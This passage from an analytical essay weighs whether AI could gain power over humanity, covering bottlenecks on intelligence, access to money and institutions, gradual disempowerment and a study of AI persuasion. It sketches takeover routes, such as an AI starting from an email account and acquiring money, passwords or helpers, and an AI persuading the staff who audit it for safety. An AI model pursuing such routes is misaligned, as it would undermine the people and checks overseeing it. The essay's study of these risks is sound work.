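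AI systems already have much of that stock, because they learn from what people have written. They can't repeat the human leap by acquiring culture, since humans have it too. They might make a different leap if millions of copies could share everything that any of them learned, which no human group can do. That advantage would come from numbers and communication, so the individual copies wouldn't have to be much more intelligent than a person.

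The other objection is that evolution favoured whatever helped creatures prosper physically and socially in the short term, not power over the planet. By that standard, AI Impacts finds it unclear that humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids. If evolution had been selecting for science and technology, there would probably have been humanlike but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains. AI developers aim directly at useful skills, so they should produce weaker versions of each ability before stronger ones.

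This is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap, but power that arrives gradually can be just as great. Developers are also not trying to build machines that can take control. If training for other goals produced that ability anyway, it would be a side effect, just as human power was a side effect of evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who rely on the comparison with chimpanzees, concede on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They accept that abilities can run into bottlenecks, but see no reason to expect these close to the human level.

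### Returns to intelligence in the world

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written the most detailed account of what might hold a very intelligent machine back. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows an idea from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

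- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, as they have with nuclear power and clinical trials.
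- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time. An AI might design a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments, or help build a larger particle accelerator. It would therefore achieve less at first than its intelligence suggests, and would achieve more as the limits loosened.

Amodei's forecast for biology illustrates the returns he has in mind. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people, roughly the number of researchers in all fields worldwide. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and thinks that enough talented researchers could increase that rate at least tenfold.

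Amodei's evidence is that the same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Both points have other explanations. Scientists who have made one discovery get more money and better colleagues for the next, and a missed opportunity is much easier to recognise afterwards. Even if he is right, a tenfold rise in the rate of discovery is one order of magnitude, while Loosemore and Goertzel expected two or three.

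Critics think he still expects too much of intelligence. The essay *the engineer as magus*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, compares his vision to computing power that a customer can turn on like a tap, and accuses him of confusing artifice with intelligence. His list of limits answers part of this criticism, but it doesn't justify treating genius as a uniform input that a company can add to any problem.

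The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how slowly people adopt new technology. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that an invention must become a useful product and organisations must then change how they work, which can take decades. Factory owners, for example, got little benefit from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings to suit the motors, some forty years after the first power stations. In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, AGI might matter greatly, but no more than the internet or smartphones did, and might arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

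The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, where someone has to approve each change, but weaker for anyone who ignores the rules. Amodei makes a similar exception for his own list, since he assumes the AI shares human goals and would not want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner.

Genewein and colleagues also warn against assuming that ASI would be omnipotent. They say that progress far beyond the human level would not guarantee a cure for ageing, digital copies of human brains or swarms of tiny robots that rearrange matter at will. Kurzweil promises several of these, but none is needed to control the future. Governments rule hundreds of millions of people without being able to cure ageing, so limits on what ASI could achieve in science are only weak evidence that it would lack political power.

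### Access to weapons, money and institutions

An intelligence that cannot communicate or move anything has no effect on the world. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) concludes that the danger comes from what a mind is connected to. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to have about a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which he could not have done with the same brain in Switzerland. Sotos adds that snakes, which have very small brains, kill about 100,000 people a year.

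*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) builds the same idea into a model. The effect of intelligence falls to zero if an agent lacks either knowledge or control, so a machine without any control would achieve no more at 1,000H than at 1H. Control also has an effect of its own, which is why leaders of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state can do enormous harm.

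Stalin is a poor example of this last point because he didn't inherit his position. He became the Communist Party's general secretary in 1922, when the post was largely administrative, and used it to appoint allies and remove rivals until he controlled the state. His political skill gained him the access that made him dangerous. A machine might likewise start with an email account and obtain money, passwords or human helpers, so the important question is how hard those are to get.

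Even a brilliant plan may need billions of doses of a virus or transmitters all over the world. Sotos thinks people could make such resources much harder to get. Producing them also takes time, which people could use to stop the plan.

Sotos also calculates the effect of adding one more dangerous mind. Suppose 3,000 biologists know how to end civilisation and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. Civilisation then has a median life of 231 years, and adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens that by only 28 days. But this assumes the machine is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates with about 50,000 biologists. Adding that machine to the original 3,000 biologists cuts the median life from 231 years to about 13. He replies that 50,000 people with this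 ability are a nearer and likelier danger. That is a reason to protect laboratories first, but the machine would still matter.

### Power without a large gap

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay on the dangers of AI, uses the same definition of a powerful system. He says this is the level at which he begins to worry about civilisation. No single copy of such a system has to be 100 times as intelligent as a person.

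A small advantage can also be enough to win if a contest goes on for long enough. Suppose two players start with 100 chips each and bet one chip a round until one of them has all 200. A player with a 51 per cent chance of winning each round ends up with all the chips about 98 per cent of the time. Starting with 10 chips against 190, the same player still wins a third of the time, compared with a twentieth in a fair game. With the same 10 chips and a 55 per cent chance in each round, the player wins 87 per cent of the time.

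The contest with equal stakes lasts about 4,800 rounds on average, or 13 years at one round a day. Real opponents would have time to notice they were losing, and could then form alliances, tax the winner, change the rules or refuse to play. The game allows none of these. The side with a small lead therefore wins most reliably when the other side can't leave the contest or doesn't realise it is losing.

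AI systems might also gain power through their numbers. If recent trends continue, copies of AI systems could outnumber people within about ten years. Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, accepts that on leading theories of economic growth, rapid progress in AI would cause runaway growth. Without intervention, a few technology companies would soon control most of the world economy, and human workers might not earn enough to live on. In that case, though, the companies' owners would hold the power.

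A group can be the majority and do most of the work without having control. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior civil servants, nearly all of them British, administered a population of almost 300 million in India. They relied on soldiers, police and clerks who were mostly Indian. British rule depended on the cooperation of these Indian workers and became much harder to sustain when more of them withdrew it. People who relied on billions of AI workers would be in a similar position to those officials, able to stay in charge for as long as the AI workers followed instructions.

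People may also give up control by choice. Companies already have an incentive to let AI make more decisions, because waiting for human approval slows it down so much. A manager who has to approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and after a while the approval means very little. The AI only has to be slightly better than an employee, or equally good and cheaper, for a company to delegate a decision to it.

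Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments have had to listen to their citizens to some extent because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did the work of these people, governments would need their citizens less, and citizens would find it harder to make governments listen.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that AI can shift power between people without acting independently. But it argues that a concentration of power is not in itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why the available means of correction would fail. One possible explanation is that people would forget how to do the work. If nobody could run a power grid without AI, voters could still demand that engineers switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout.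 That would be a loss of control in the strong sense, and it could happen even if the AI were no more intelligent than the engineers it replaced.

### Persuasion as a test

Persuasion is one of the abilities Bostrom's argument relies on, and researchers can measure it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

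The human persuaders included winners of an earlier persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

In the last experiment, the persuaders tried to get people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Each effect below is the difference from people who had chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

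| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's effect | AI's effect divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 12.9 points | 2.7 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 12.8 points | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 12.9 points | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 13.8 points | 1.4 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 12.8 points | 1.9 |
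| Professional canvassers, asking for donations | 6.6 pence | 21.3 pence | 3.2 |

The donation result is the largest, at about half an order of magnitude, but it is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. It also compares increases in giving, not total amounts. If people in the comparison group had given 30 pence on average (an invented figure), the totals would be 51 pence after talking to the AI and 37 pence after talking to a canvasser, a ratio of only 1.4.

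The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

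More claims have diminishing returns. Going from 12 to 37 claims added 4.2 points. If each further tripling added about the same, doubling the AI's full effect would take roughly 1,500 claims in one conversation. A person reading at normal speed gets through only about 3,400 words in 14 minutes, so a more intelligent AI would have to find better arguments rather than more of them.

Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference between them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, although the ratio had risen from 1.8 to almost 5. Reporting only the ratio would make it seem that the AI's advantage had grown. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a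 new donation.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They would probably not accept the donation result as a refutation, because they had already dismissed similar tests on the grounds that many people give to charity willingly. Nobody in the experiments had to risk a job, reveal a password or hand over savings.

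For public opinion, the number of conversations an AI can hold may matter more than its advantage in each one. Suppose one conversation in 100 changed a vote (again an invented rate). A party that needed to switch 50,000 votes to win an election would have to hold five million conversations. At 14 minutes each, that is over a million hours, or almost 600 years of full-time work for one canvasser. An AI no more persuasive than the canvasser could hold them all in a week, though the party would still have to find five million voters willing to talk to an AI for 14 minutes.

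The power would go first to the people who used such systems. Hackenburg and colleagues expect rich companies, campaigns and governments to benefit most if access is unequal. If everyone has access, the companies that build the systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

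Persuasion is also only one form of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and finds that AI now has mostly epistemic and narrative power, meaning influence over what people know and the stories they tell. A machine that can change opinions doesn't thereby command the police or own a bank. Still, a machine half an order of magnitude more persuasive than humans might swing a close election, while chess engines gain no power from their much larger lead over human players.

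An AI acting for itself might need to persuade only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the employees who audit AI systems and decide whether they are safe to use. We can't infer from their experiments how well such people would resist, because the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, with at most a pound at stake and no reason to suspect a trick.
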